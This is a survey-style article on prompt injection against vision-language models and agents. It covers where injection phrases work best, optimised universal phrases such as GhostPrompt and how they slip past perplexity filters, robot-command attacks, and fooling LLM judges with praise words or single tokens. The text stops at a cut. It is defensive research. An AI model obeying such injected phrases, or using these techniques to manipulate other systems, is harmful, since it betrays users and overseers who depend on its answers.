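# Universal injection phrases in multimodal prompts: how their position affects their power to override what an image shows

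## How a phrase can compete with an image inside a multimodal prompt

A vision-language model (VLM) is a program that takes images and text and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and interpret medical scans, and the answers should depend on what the picture shows. An injection phrase is a short string added to the model's input to change the answer. It can be an instruction, such as an order to report a scan as healthy, or a false claim about the picture. If the model answers a question correctly without the phrase but contradicts the image with it, the phrase has overridden the image.

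An injection phrase that works unchanged on many questions and images is a bigger problem than one written for a single image, since anyone can copy it. How well it works may depend on where it appears in the prompt. No published experiment seems to have tested the same phrase at the beginning, middle and end of a prompt that also contains an image, so the available evidence comes from studies that varied different things and measured success in different ways.

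### Turning a picture into tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represent each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. An image must also be turned into vectors before a language model can use it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models (VLMs), describes how a VLM usually combines a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. The encoder typically cuts the image into small squares called patches, makes a vector for each, and mixes information between patches so that each vector also reflects the patch's surroundings. A small network called a projector then converts these vectors to the size the language model expects, producing visual tokens.

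According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16 and leaves 256 visual tokens. Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from China, compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, so a larger image yields more tokens, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). It also adds features from three levels of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model.

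Images take up most of the tokens in a multimodal prompt. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, counted the tokens in 30 prompts for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and found an average of 2,305 for the image and about 65 for all the text. A twenty-token injection phrase would make up less than 1% of such a prompt. But token counts are a poor guide to influence, because the question is nearly as short and the model is supposed to act on it.

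Applications do not hand the model a bare string of tokens. They hand over a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some content, and Hugging Face's *Multimodal templates*, a guide from the company behind a widely used model library, explains that each piece of content carries a label marking it as image, video or text. A chat template flattens this list into one sequence. It puts special markers around each turn, and the visual tokens go into the slot where the image stood. From there on the model does one thing. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* calls this the critical insight about chat models: whether or not they have had chat training, they continue a sequence of tokens. For an answer with tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, the model computes

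P(answer) = p(a₁ | prompt) × p(a₂ | prompt, a₁) × p(a₃ | prompt, a₁, a₂) × …

where "prompt" means every visual and text token in the sequence. The first factor comes from the vector at the last position of the prompt. Anything that is to sway the start of the answer, whether a patch of the image or an injected phrase, has to reach that position.

### What causal attention allows

Attention carries information from one position to another. For every position, the model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. Position i then receives a weighted sum of the values across positions, and the weight on position j grows with the match between the query at i and the key at j. In most language models, a causal mask sets the weight to zero whenever j comes after i, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

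The causal mask usually applies to visual tokens too. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) explains that visual tokens can therefore attend to earlier visual tokens and earlier text, but not to later instructions. When the image comes first, its keys and values contain no information from the user's text. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) describes them as purely visual information that the model computes once and stores for later text tokens to retrieve.

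Text can change how the model encodes an image only if it comes before the image, though later text can still change how the model uses the image. Abhinandan and colleagues measured this effect in Qwen3-VL. They used cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) to compare the patch vectors the model produces for an image alone with those it produces when a question is present. With the question after the image, the mean similarity was 0.91, and they attributed the shortfall to the system message, which still came before the image. With the question before the image, the mean fell to 0.86, and similarity in the most affected patches fell to 0.62. These were ordinary questions, not attacks, and the shifted patches still corresponded to the right objects. A phrase placed before an image therefore has an additional way to influence the answer, but this measurement does not show that the influence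 leads to errors.

In some models, tokens can also attend to tokens that come after them. Gemma 3 lets the patches of one image attend to each other in both directions, but not to later text. T5Gemma 2, a related model, feeds visual tokens into a bidirectional encoder, where any token can attend to tokens on either side, so a phrase after the image could also change how the image is encoded.

The position of the phrase and the position of the image are separate variables. When a prompt to a causal model puts the image first, as most developers recommend, all of the user's text comes after the image and cannot change how the model encodes it. If an injection phrase works better at the end of that text than at the beginning, the cause must therefore lie in how later positions read the text. When the image comes last, the difference could come from either the image's encoding or how later positions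 read the text. Readers can't tell which case applies if an experiment reports only the phrase's position.

### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection got its name before VLMs were in wide use. In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when told to translate text, would obey an instruction inside that text instead. Willison (2022) proposed the term the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Developers were building applications by joining the user's text to their own instructions in a single string, and Willison compared this to SQL injection, a flaw in which a database executes commands that an attacker types into a form. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

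In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who adds instructions to the developer's. In an indirect injection, a third party plants the instruction in material the application will read, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot and other systems. They also pointed out that an image could carry the injected prompt if the model can process images, and they built an example.

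Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) took up that idea a few months later in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. Adding the instruction to the input as visible text in a picture or a spoken command in a recording failed on the two open models they tried, LLaVA and PandaGPT. They then used optimisation to find changes to the pixels or the waveform that would make the model output text of their choosing. This text was either the attacker's message to the user or an instruction that stayed in the conversation history and steered later replies. The models could still discuss what the picture showed. The results were a handful of proofs of concept made with full access to the models' weights, and they left perturbations that work on any image to future work.

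Where the phrase can go also depends on who the attacker is. A user can type it anywhere in the user text. A third party who supplies a document or a picture can't choose whether that item comes early or late in the prompt, because the application's template sets its position.

### What "universal" can mean

The idea of a reusable attack phrase comes from work on text alone. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short token sequences that push a model towards a chosen output when added to the front or end of any input. Where an ordinary attack fits its trigger to one input, theirs minimises the average loss over a whole dataset:

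trigger* = argmin over triggers of E[ L(target, f(trigger; input)) ]

Here f is the model, L measures how far its output is from the attacker's target, and E is the average over inputs. The search starts from a dummy sequence and repeatedly replaces tokens with ones that should lower the loss, according to the gradient. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single word made one model label 99.43% of the true entailments as contradictions.

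Once someone has found a universal trigger phrase, others can use it without access to the target model, which is the practical danger of universality. NIST calls an attack "universal" if it works across separate queries and "transferable" if it carries over to other models. A trigger that works across queries on one model may work much less often on others. For reading-comprehension questions that ask "who", Wallace and colleagues fitted a trigger to one model and got the exact answer they wanted 48.3% of the time. On three other models, the same trigger succeeded 21.9%, 15.4% and 4.2% of the time. They built it only for "who" questions and used separate triggers for "why", "when" and "where".

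A doctored picture may mislead a model whatever the user asks about it, which makes it universal across questions, but the same pixel changes may do nothing on another picture. An attacker can paste the same phrase next to any image, so the test of whether the phrase is universal across images is how often it works on images that weren't used to choose it. Whether it also works on other models needs a separate test.

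### Where a phrase can stand

A phrase can appear at the beginning, middle or end of the user's text, and that text can come before, after or around the image. The phrase can also appear in an earlier turn of the conversation or in the image itself. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) placed injections in the prompt text, in the target image, and in the image just before the target.

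For a model with a causal mask, the place of the phrase settles whether it can touch the encoding of the image:

| Place of the phrase | Can it alter how the model encodes the image? |
|---|---|
| Beginning, middle or end of the user text, image first | No |
| Beginning, middle or end of the user text, image last | Yes |
| User text on both sides of the image | Only if the phrase is in the part before the image |
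| An earlier turn | Yes, if the image arrives later |
| Inside the image | Yes, since the encoder processes the phrase along with the rest of the picture |

The last row covers typographic injection, or readable text in an image. Unlike the other cases, this text reaches the language model as visual tokens, and it works only if the encoder can recognize the letters.

### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the attack works, but definitions of success vary. *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines an attack as a small change to the input that alters the output. Taken literally, this would count turning a wrong answer into a right one as a success. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) separates untargeted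 attacks, which drive the output away from the truth, from targeted attacks, which drive it towards something the attacker chose. For injection phrases, the corresponding terms are disruption, where the answer changes, and targeted injection, where it changes to what the attacker wanted.

In a hypothetical test, a researcher gives a model 100 questions, each with its own picture and four answer options, of which option C is always wrong. The injection phrase says that the answer is C. Without the phrase, the model gets 80 questions right and 20 wrong, and never picks C. When the phrase is added at the end of the user text, the 20 wrong answers stay the same, but 30 of the 80 correct answers become wrong, with 22 switching to C and 8 to other wrong options.

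The researcher then moves the phrase to the beginning and changes nothing else. Now 25 of the 80 answers are wrong. Eighteen are the same wrong answers as when the phrase was at the end, and seven are new errors. The other 12 answers that were wrong before are now correct.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ASR, phrase at the end | (20 + 30) / 100 wrong answers | 50% |
| ASR after subtracting baseline errors | 50% − 20% | 30% |
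| Targeted rate | 22 / 100 answers of C | 22% |
| Flip rate between end and beginning | (12 + 7) / 100 changed answers | 19% |

Any of the four figures could go in an abstract. The raw figure includes 20 errors that the model makes even without the phrase. Subtracting them gives the number of overrides here only because the phrase happened to correct none of those errors. If it had corrected five, subtraction would give 25%, even though there would still be 30 overrides. There is also a case for dividing by 80 instead of 100, which gives 37.5%, because a phrase can override the image only where the model was right without it.

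Of the four figures, only the flip rate is about position, and it counts changed answers that a comparison of ASRs misses. Moving the phrase to the beginning lowers the raw ASR from 50% to just 45%, but 19 answers change. But the flip rate does not show which position is stronger. It also needs a control, because a model that samples its answers at random will change some of them between two identical runs.

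Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published attack success rates (ASRs) differ so much in meaning, across studies and even within one, that comparing them can be worthless. Their examples are jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, but the argument also applies to injection phrases. Some jailbreak studies score a single response, while others pick the most promising of several.

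Subtracting each model's baseline error rate can reverse a ranking of which models are most vulnerable to injection. Clusmann and colleagues showed models images of cancerous lesions and injected instructions to overlook them. Across all injection routes combined, GPT-4o missed 89% of lesions and Reka Core, another commercial model, missed 92%. Without any injection, GPT-4o missed 22% and Reka Core 41%. The paper subtracts these baselines, which gives attack success rates of 67% for GPT-4o and 51% for Reka Core.

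## Experiments that place a hand-written phrase at the beginning, middle or end

A researcher can measure the effect of position alone by moving one hand-written injection phrase from the beginning of the text to the middle and then to the end, while keeping the image, the question and every other word the same. Researchers have done this with text-only prompts, but in prompts with an image they have tested only some of the positions or have changed the phrase along with its position.

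### Positions tested with an image in the prompt

Most experiments that pair an image with false text put the text in only one position. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) put a misleading caption before the question in five sets of visual reasoning problems, and accuracy fell in open models derived from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) reports a similar test with video, in which a false caption before each question made every model do worse. Because neither test varied the caption's position, these results don't show whether a caption is more or less effective at the beginning than elsewhere.

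Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correct Answers*, came closer. They showed models photographs and asked whether a claim about two objects was true, for example that one stood to the left of the other. They put a hint next to the question, naming the two objects and their relation. The harmful version of the hint swapped the objects' roles. The prompt told the model to answer the question even if the hint was inaccurate.

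When the hint came after the question, the swapped version lowered a Qwen3 model's accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, from 88.0%. It lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 2.3 points, from 85.9%, which is within the margin of error. Putting the hint before the question did at least as much harm to the Qwen3 model and more to GPT-4.1-mini, so the later position was not stronger in this experiment. However, each question had its own hint rather than a universal phrase, and the experiment did not test a middle position.

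Two older experiments moved a reusable phrase, but they do not show how position affects its power to override an image either. In *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), the attack worked equally well wherever the trigger word stood in the text, but the attackers had altered the image beforehand so that the word would activate the attack. *Discovering Universal Semantic Triggers for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) covers all three positions, and its triggers tended to have more effect at the beginning or in the middle than at the end. However, the targets were image generators, so the prompt contained no image to override.

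### VLA-Fool: three phrases, two positions

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written command and outputs a robot's movements. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) built a set of attacks on such models called VLA-Fool. They tested the attacks in simulation on OpenVLA, an open 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on the LIBERO benchmark. LIBERO has four suites of tasks. Spatial tasks depend on where things are, Object tasks on picking out the right item, and Goal tasks on reaching a stated result. Long tasks require several steps in sequence.

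Three of the attacks add hand-written text to a correct command. One puts a misdirecting instruction at the beginning, which casts the robot as an adversary with a different objective. Another puts a reset instruction at the end, telling the model to disregard the command and do something else. The last also goes at the end and consists of random code, meant to upset the way the model splits text into tokens. The failure rate is the share of runs in which the robot did not complete its task:

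| Added text | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdirecting instruction, beginning | 23.81% | 63.33% | 33.33% | 41.47% | 40.54% |
| Reset instruction, end | 69.05% | 53.33% | 88.10% | 75.00% | 71.31% |
| Random code, end | 69.05% | 76.67% | 100% | 83.33% | 82.26% |

On average, the text at the end did about twice as much damage. Yan and colleagues chose the end because they expected the model to rely on the last tokens when it generates an action. The averages are consistent with that idea, but also with position having no effect and the misdirecting instruction being a weaker phrase.

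In the Object suite, the two phrases placed at the end differ by 23 points, which shows that wording can matter a lot even when position is the same. The reset instruction did less damage than the misdirecting one, the reverse of the order in the other suites. That reversal may be noise. The failure rates for text attacks on Object are all multiples of 1/30, and if there were 30 runs per attack, the difference is only 19 failures against 16.

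The table also has no row for runs without an attack, so it doesn't show how many of these failures the robot would have had anyway. That number depends on the suite. On Object, the robot failed 43% of the time under even the mildest text attack, which only made quantifiers and spatial terms vaguer, so ordinary failures could account for much of the 53% and 63%. On Spatial, it failed 14% of the time under one kind of image noise, so its failure rate without any attack is probably no higher than that. The gap between 24% and 69% on Spatial is too big for ordinary failures to explain. The two attacks do differ in effect, but the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from the words and how much from their position.

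Swapping the phrases would have helped, with the misdirecting instruction at the end and the reset instruction at the beginning. Even then, an instruction to disregard what came before makes no sense at the beginning, where nothing precedes it. Some phrases only work in certain positions, so a fair test needs one that makes sense in any position.

VLA-Fool also doesn't test whether text can override an image, because the added text competed with the user's command and made no claim about the picture. A run counted as a failure whatever the robot did instead of following the command, so the failure rates measure disruption rather than targeted injection.

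### Text-only tests that keep the wording fixed

The largest early test was BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections that Yi, Kiciman and colleagues introduced in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023). They inserted each malicious instruction at the beginning, middle and end of emails, news articles, tables and code questions, which gave 86,250 test prompts. On the four models whose results they broke down by position, attacks succeeded most often at the end, followed by the beginning and then the middle. They suggested that training data often puts instructions at the end of a sample, so models learn to give that position more weight. The models date from 2023 and earlier, and GPT-4 was the strongest.

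In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on AI agents, which are language models that use tools to read files and messages and then act on them. The agents worked through 30 long tasks in coding, office workflows and general tool use, during which they came across text from 36 places that an attacker might control, such as a web page, a calendar entry or a file in a code repository. The researchers put the same attack text at the start, middle or end of one such place and used a script to check whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. They counted only trials in which the agent had read the injection.

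A third experiment comes closer to testing override, because the inserted text contradicts evidence in the prompt. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model received worked solutions to 500 school mathematics problems, with the same wrong answer inserted at the beginning, middle or end of the solution. The score is how often the model gave that answer.

| Text-only test | Beginning | Middle | End |
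|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, coding (GPT-5.4) | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Agents, workflow (GPT-5.4) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Agents, tool use (GPT-4o) | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Wrong answer in a worked solution | 5% | 1% | 39% |

The phrase is most effective at the end in every row, but the margins vary widely. Its lead over the beginning is 0.4 points in coding, which is too small to mean much, and 34 points in the worked solutions. As a control, the experimenters replaced the wrong answer at the end with an empty sentence of reassurance. The model then gave the wrong answer in none of 100 cases, compared with 32% when the phrase contained the wrong answer in the same sample. Both content and position matter, because the same wrong answer placed at the beginning succeeded only 5% of the time. The experimenters' conclusion that the content drives the effect and not the position is therefore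 too strong.

For the agents, the kind of document mattered more than the instruction's position within it. GPT-5.4 followed an injected instruction 2.6 times as often in a repository's documentation as in its code or data files. Guo and colleagues call this the trust region effect, in which agents behave as if they trusted some parts of their surroundings more than others. They inferred it from the agents' behaviour, without looking for anything like trust inside the models. The ranking of sources also varied between agents. In the tool-use tasks, GPT-4o was most susceptible to web pages, reviews and local files, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to shared documents and calendar entries.

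Some newer agents resist injection so well that the phrase's position can make little difference. With the same attack text, GPT-5.6 carried out the attacker's goal in 0.6% of coding trials and in none of the others, and Claude Opus 5 stayed at or below 2.6%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 67% in coding. A test on a resistant model can therefore find no effect of position simply because the phrase is too weak to work anywhere in the prompt.

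### What carries over to prompts with images

We can reasonably expect a phrase to have some advantage at the end in a causal VLM when the image comes first. The model processes the user's text with the same layers as any other text, so if training has made it favour late instructions, adding an image probably won't change that. This prediction did not hold for the hints that Ma and colleagues tested with images.

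The size of the effect in the agent tests does not carry over to short visual questions, where the start and end of the text are only a few dozen tokens apart. In the agent tests, moving the injected text from start to end takes it across a whole file or web page. A long prompt with a report or chat history attached would be more like the text-only experiments.

An agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's, since nothing in the file contradicts the injected instruction. A phrase that denies what a picture shows also has to override contrary evidence, and the model can give only one answer. The worked solutions are the closest text-only equivalent, but their evidence was a chain of sentences, which may affect a model differently from an image.

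### Confounds in position tests

Wording confounds the results of VLA-Fool, and its effect can be as large as any effect of position in these experiments. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, gave GPT-4o-mini the same malicious goal in the same place and changed only the phrasing. A plain request succeeded in 25% of trials and one that assigned the model a new role succeeded in 75%, with 20 trials for each. Even when Ma and colleagues only reordered the three parts of their hint, the gap between the harmless and harmful versions changed by almost 10 points in Qwen3.

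Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, initially changed position and wording together when they tested injections in documents turned into page images. Qwen3-VL-8B added the attacker's text to its answer in 5% of trials when the command stood inside the document, and in over half when the command had its own page and also referred to the user's question. The team then tested the two changes separately. Repeating the user's question in the command raised success by 18 to 30 points over a generic version. With the wording held fixed, moving the command further from the evidence it cited also raised success on page images.

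Moving a phrase changes its distance from the answer, and a model that reads its answer from the last position may be easier to sway with a phrase close to that position. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports attacks on a small model that sorts film reviews. The attack succeeded 26% of the time with the tokens at the beginning, 58% with them nine-tenths of the way through the review, which the experimenters treated as the interior, and 97% with them at the end. Each attack used ten optimised tokens, but the tokens themselves may have differed between positions.

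Results differed at a larger scale, when the order in which agents read whole documents was varied. Guo and colleagues ran one workflow task with four documents in all 24 possible reading orders. Injections succeeded 6.8% of the time in the document read first and 4.9% in the document read last, with overlapping margins of error, so late text had no advantage. This may be because an agent acts after each document, so every injection is recent at some point.

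The kind of text between the phrase and the model's answer may matter more than the number of tokens. In BIPIA's summarisation task, the document ended the prompt, and the average attack success rate across 25 models was 20%. In the tasks with emails, web pages and tables, the user's question came after the document, and the averages were between 6% and 8%. Yi and colleagues thought the closing question might explain the gap, though summarising also differs from answering questions in other ways. The same issue arises in visual prompts, where a phrase at the "end" might come before or after the question or the answer options.

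Message role is easy to mistake for position, because the end of a prompt is often the user's own message, while text from a web page or file tends to come earlier. When Guo and colleagues put their attack text at the end of the user's instruction, GPT-5.4 carried out six of the seven harmful coding goals at least 66% of the time. When they put the same text in a README file, it carried out only two of them more than 17% of the time. An experiment that compares a phrase typed by the user at the end with one planted in the middle would therefore attribute to position an effect that comes largely from the user's authority.

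When a prompt includes an image, the phrase's position relative to the image also matters, because only earlier text can affect how a causal model encodes the image. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) confirms this for Qwen3-VL-8B, where swapping prompts changed the values at the image's positions only if the prompt came first. Moving a phrase from before the image to after it therefore removes that influence but also brings the phrase closer to the answer, and these two changes could have opposite effects. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, found that models followed the text over the image more often when the text came first, although a simple advantage for the end would predict the opposite.

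A last confound arises with agents, which may finish a task before they reach the phrase. In Rashidi's main experiment, attack success fell from 60% when the attack was in the first tool's output to 10% when it was in the third's. But in 13 of the 20 trials with the third tool, the agent finished before reaching the attack. Among trials where the agent saw the attack, it succeeded in 12 of 18 for the first tool, 4 of 7 for the second and 2 of 7 for the third. This decline is gentler, and the later groups are too small to support firm conclusions. The same problem affects agents that work through a series of screenshots, but not a VLM that receives its whole prompt at once. In surgical video, when an injection appears is also a variable.

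### A design that would separate them

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, use a text-only design that addresses most of these confounds. They wrote six versions of a cue that points to one answer option and put each at four positions: before the question, just before the answer options, just after the options, and at the very end. For cues that named a wrong option, they took the questions the model answered correctly without a cue and counted how often it switched to the named option, which is the text-only equivalent of counting targeted overrides.

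They had also trained Gemma and Llama models to ignore cues, always placing the cue before the question, and the resistance mostly faded when the cue came after the options. Late cues might simply have been stronger from the start. Because they had tested each wording at each position, they could check this by comparing only the combinations that had been about equally effective before training. For one training method on Llama, training removed 82% of the cue's effect when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them. The position of cues in training can therefore create a position effect, which fits the explanation Yi and colleagues gave for the effect they found. Detectors trained on injections at one position have a similar weakness at others, according to *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025).

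To adapt this design to VLMs, a researcher would add a picture that contradicts the cue and test every combination of wording and position twice, once with the image first and once with it last. Six wordings, four positions and two image placements make 48 conditions, or 19,200 prompts with the 400 questions that Gupta and colleagues used. That is less than a quarter of the size of BIPIA's test set.

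## Phrases learned by optimisation to work across many images

An attacker with a model's weights can search for an injection phrase automatically, as Wallace and colleagues did for text. But a phrase fitted to one picture may not work on others. In *GhostPrompt*, Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026) aimed to learn a single phrase that would also work on pictures not used in the search.

### Universal phrases against text-only judges

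The idea had already worked on language models that grade text, often called LLM judges. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, attacked FlanT5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter open model, while it scored news summaries and chat replies. They searched for the English word that most raised the average score when added to the end of the training texts, then for a second word to follow it, and so on up to four words. Most of the resulting phrases were strings of praise words.

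On new texts, the four-word phrases raised the average score for overall quality from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5 for summaries, and from 2.93 to 4.63 for chat replies. The attacked summary nearly always ranked first out of 16. When the judge had to choose between two texts, a separately learned phrase raised a summary's average chance of winning only from 50% to 51.3%.

The phrases worked less reliably on other judges. The same four words raised Llama 2's average score for summaries from 3.74 to 4.44 but lowered GPT-3.5's from 3.76 to 3.52. GPT-3.5 was more susceptible to shorter phrases, and Raina and colleagues suggested that the longer ones might overfit the model used in the search.

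Some judges are so easy to fool that an attacker doesn't need to search for a phrase that works. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges replies that contained only a punctuation mark or a stock opening. On one set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted such replies as correct 66% of the time on average and GPT-4o 10%, while Claude 4 and o1 accepted fewer than 1%. Training a judge on 20,000 truncated solutions labelled as wrong brought its acceptance rate for such replies close to zero. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) attributes the weakness to judges that solve the question themselves instead of assessing the reply.

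The phrases in these experiments only had to work across texts, with no image to override. Researchers have since attacked judges that also read images.

### Why a phrase fitted to one image may fail on the next

When a prompt includes a picture, the simplest search looks for the phrase δ that minimises

L( f(x, t + δ), y )

Here x is the image, t is the prompt template, f is the model and y is the answer the attacker wants. L measures how unlikely the model is to give that answer. The image stays the same throughout the search, so the phrase can come to rely on that image. Suppose the attacker wants the model to call a picture black, and the search uses a photograph taken at night. A phrase that works only because the sky is dark will score as well as one that works on any picture.

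One way to make a phrase work across images is to minimise its average loss over many of them, much as Wallace and colleagues averaged over texts. Zeng and colleagues built a multi-image version as a baseline. However, a phrase with a low average loss can still fail on kinds of picture that are rare or missing in the training set.

### Training against the least favourable image

GhostPrompt replaces the plain average with a min-max objective:

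min over δ of E[ max over v of L( f(x + v, t + δ), y ) ]

E is the average over images, and v is a change to the pixels. The inner maximisation alters the image to make the attacker's answer as unlikely as possible with the current phrase. The outer minimisation then changes the phrase to make that answer likely again on the altered image. Training alternates between the two, updating the phrase several times for each update to the image.

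The altered images are used only in training. In the attack itself, the user supplies an ordinary picture and the attacker controls only the text. A phrase that works even on images designed to defeat it should depend little on the details of any one picture. This isn't guaranteed, because the alternating steps only approximate the worst image, and an image altered to resist a phrase may differ from the photographs that users supply.

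Luo et al. (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, had done the reverse, training one adversarial image to mislead a model whatever the user asked. They trained the image against prompts that they were also optimising to counteract it.

### Why the tokens need a continuous relaxation

Phrases are harder to optimise than images. A pixel can become slightly brighter, and the gradient shows how that would affect the loss, but each token is an item from a fixed vocabulary, with nothing halfway between "cat" and "bicycle". Trying every combination is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token phrases. GCG, a common search method for attacks on text models, uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and then tests many candidates, which is slow.

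GhostPrompt uses a continuous relaxation, in which each position in the phrase holds a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary during training. No text corresponds to such a mixture, but the model works on vectors and can process a blend of token vectors like any other. The weights can change gradually, so one gradient calculation can improve every position at once. After training, the method keeps the token with the largest weight at each position. This can make the phrase less effective, because the model now receives whole tokens instead of the mixtures used in training. Zeng and colleagues report that their method took about 70% less time than the other attacks that use the model's weights.

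They also added two terms to the text loss. One makes the prompt's internal representation resemble that of harmless instructions, and the other favours tokens that the model would predict next. Removing the first term lowered the success rate by an average of about 6 percentage points across three models, while removing the second changed it by less than 2 points on each model. Even the 6-point drop is somewhat uncertain, because the complete method scored 51% on InstructBLIP in this comparison and 55% in the main results, apparently with the same target and image set.

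### How often the learned phrases worked

Zeng and colleagues tested four open models from 2023: MiniGPT-4, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5. They took prompt templates from two collections of questions about pictures and images from two standard datasets, MS-COCO and ImageNet. They counted an attack as successful if the reply matched the target. The targets included "Yes", "too late", "I'm sorry" and the claim that the image is black. Success rates for that last target on MS-COCO were:

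| Method | MiniGPT-4 | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-image baseline | 37% | 34% | 35% | 31% |
| GCG-Transfer | 44% | 43% | 40% | 24% |
| TAP | 45% | 43% | 40% | 25% |
| GhostPrompt | 57% | 54% | 52% | 35% |

TAP uses a language model to write and refine readable attack prompts, without access to the target's weights. Across both image sets, GhostPrompt succeeded 57–64% of the time on MiniGPT-4, 54–61% on BLIP-2 and 47–55% on InstructBLIP, but only 32–36% on LLaVA. The paper's headline improvement of "over 30%" is relative. In the table, GhostPrompt beat the best other method by 12 percentage points on MiniGPT-4 and 4 percentage points on LLaVA.

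Averaging over several images did not reliably beat GCG-Transfer. On BLIP-2 with MS-COCO images, it did worse for "Yes" (31% against 42%) and better for "too late" (37% against 29%). Even with 1,000 training images, a baseline improved quickly and then levelled off well below GhostPrompt, which uses 20 by default.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the worst-case images. That is plausible, but their multi-image baseline also used GCG's token search and lacked GhostPrompt's additional loss terms. They don't say whether the 1,000-image baseline had the same differences. A cleaner test would change GhostPrompt only by removing the step that alters the images.

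The evidence that the phrases carry over to other models is weaker. When the team fitted phrases to MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 together and tried them on other models, GhostPrompt beat all the other methods that use weights. It also beat TAP and a similar attack, PAIR, in two of three tests. But the team acknowledges that transfer between very different architectures and performance on commercial models such as GPT-4V are both limited.

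The experiment also does not show that one phrase works across questions. "Universal" here means that the phrase can be reused across images with the same prompt template. The attacker adds the phrase to that template, which might then spread through a website where people share prompts. A user who copies the template supplies a new picture but keeps the attacker's text.

### Length, placement and defences

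The learned phrase always comes at the end of the template. Moving it to the beginning afterwards wouldn't be a fair test of position, because the search optimised it for the end. Learning a new phrase for each position would change the wording as well as the position.

Zeng and colleagues report one result that is relevant to placement. To get past a filter, they repeated the template four times before the phrase, which moved the phrase further from the start of the prompt but left it at the end. Against a written warning to ignore malicious content, the attack succeeded 56% of the time with the repetition and 58% without it. Extra text before a final phrase apparently made little difference to MiniGPT-4. Extra text after the phrase might matter more, but they didn't test that.

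They varied the phrase's length only to see whether a prompt-injection detector would catch it. Shorter and more fluent phrases were harder to detect. How length affects the attack's success on a VLM remains unknown, and results from the text-only judges suggest that the effect could differ between the model used in the search and other models.

The other defence tests also used MiniGPT-4. Splitting the input into different tokens left the success rate at 54%. A perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, cut it to 13%. Repeating the template raised success back to 46% by making the whole prompt look more ordinary. TAP's readable prompts reached 43% against the same filter, so GhostPrompt lost most of its advantage over them. Zeng and colleagues note that the filter rejects too many harmless prompts.

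Retraining the model on 100 attacked prompts paired with correct answers lowered the attack success rate from about 60% to 20%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from about 92% to 65%. That drop in accuracy may be due more to the retraining set, which was small and had the same kind of attack in every example, than to adversarial training in general.

### VisInject: a universal image that rarely delivers its message

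In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) studied the opposite arrangement, in which the user asks an ordinary question and the image carries the attack. They started with a method from *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2025) that optimises one synthetic image to elicit a chosen reply to any question. Liu and Lao used 60 harmless questions to optimise each image to elicit one of seven messages, such as a web address or a false claim about an election.

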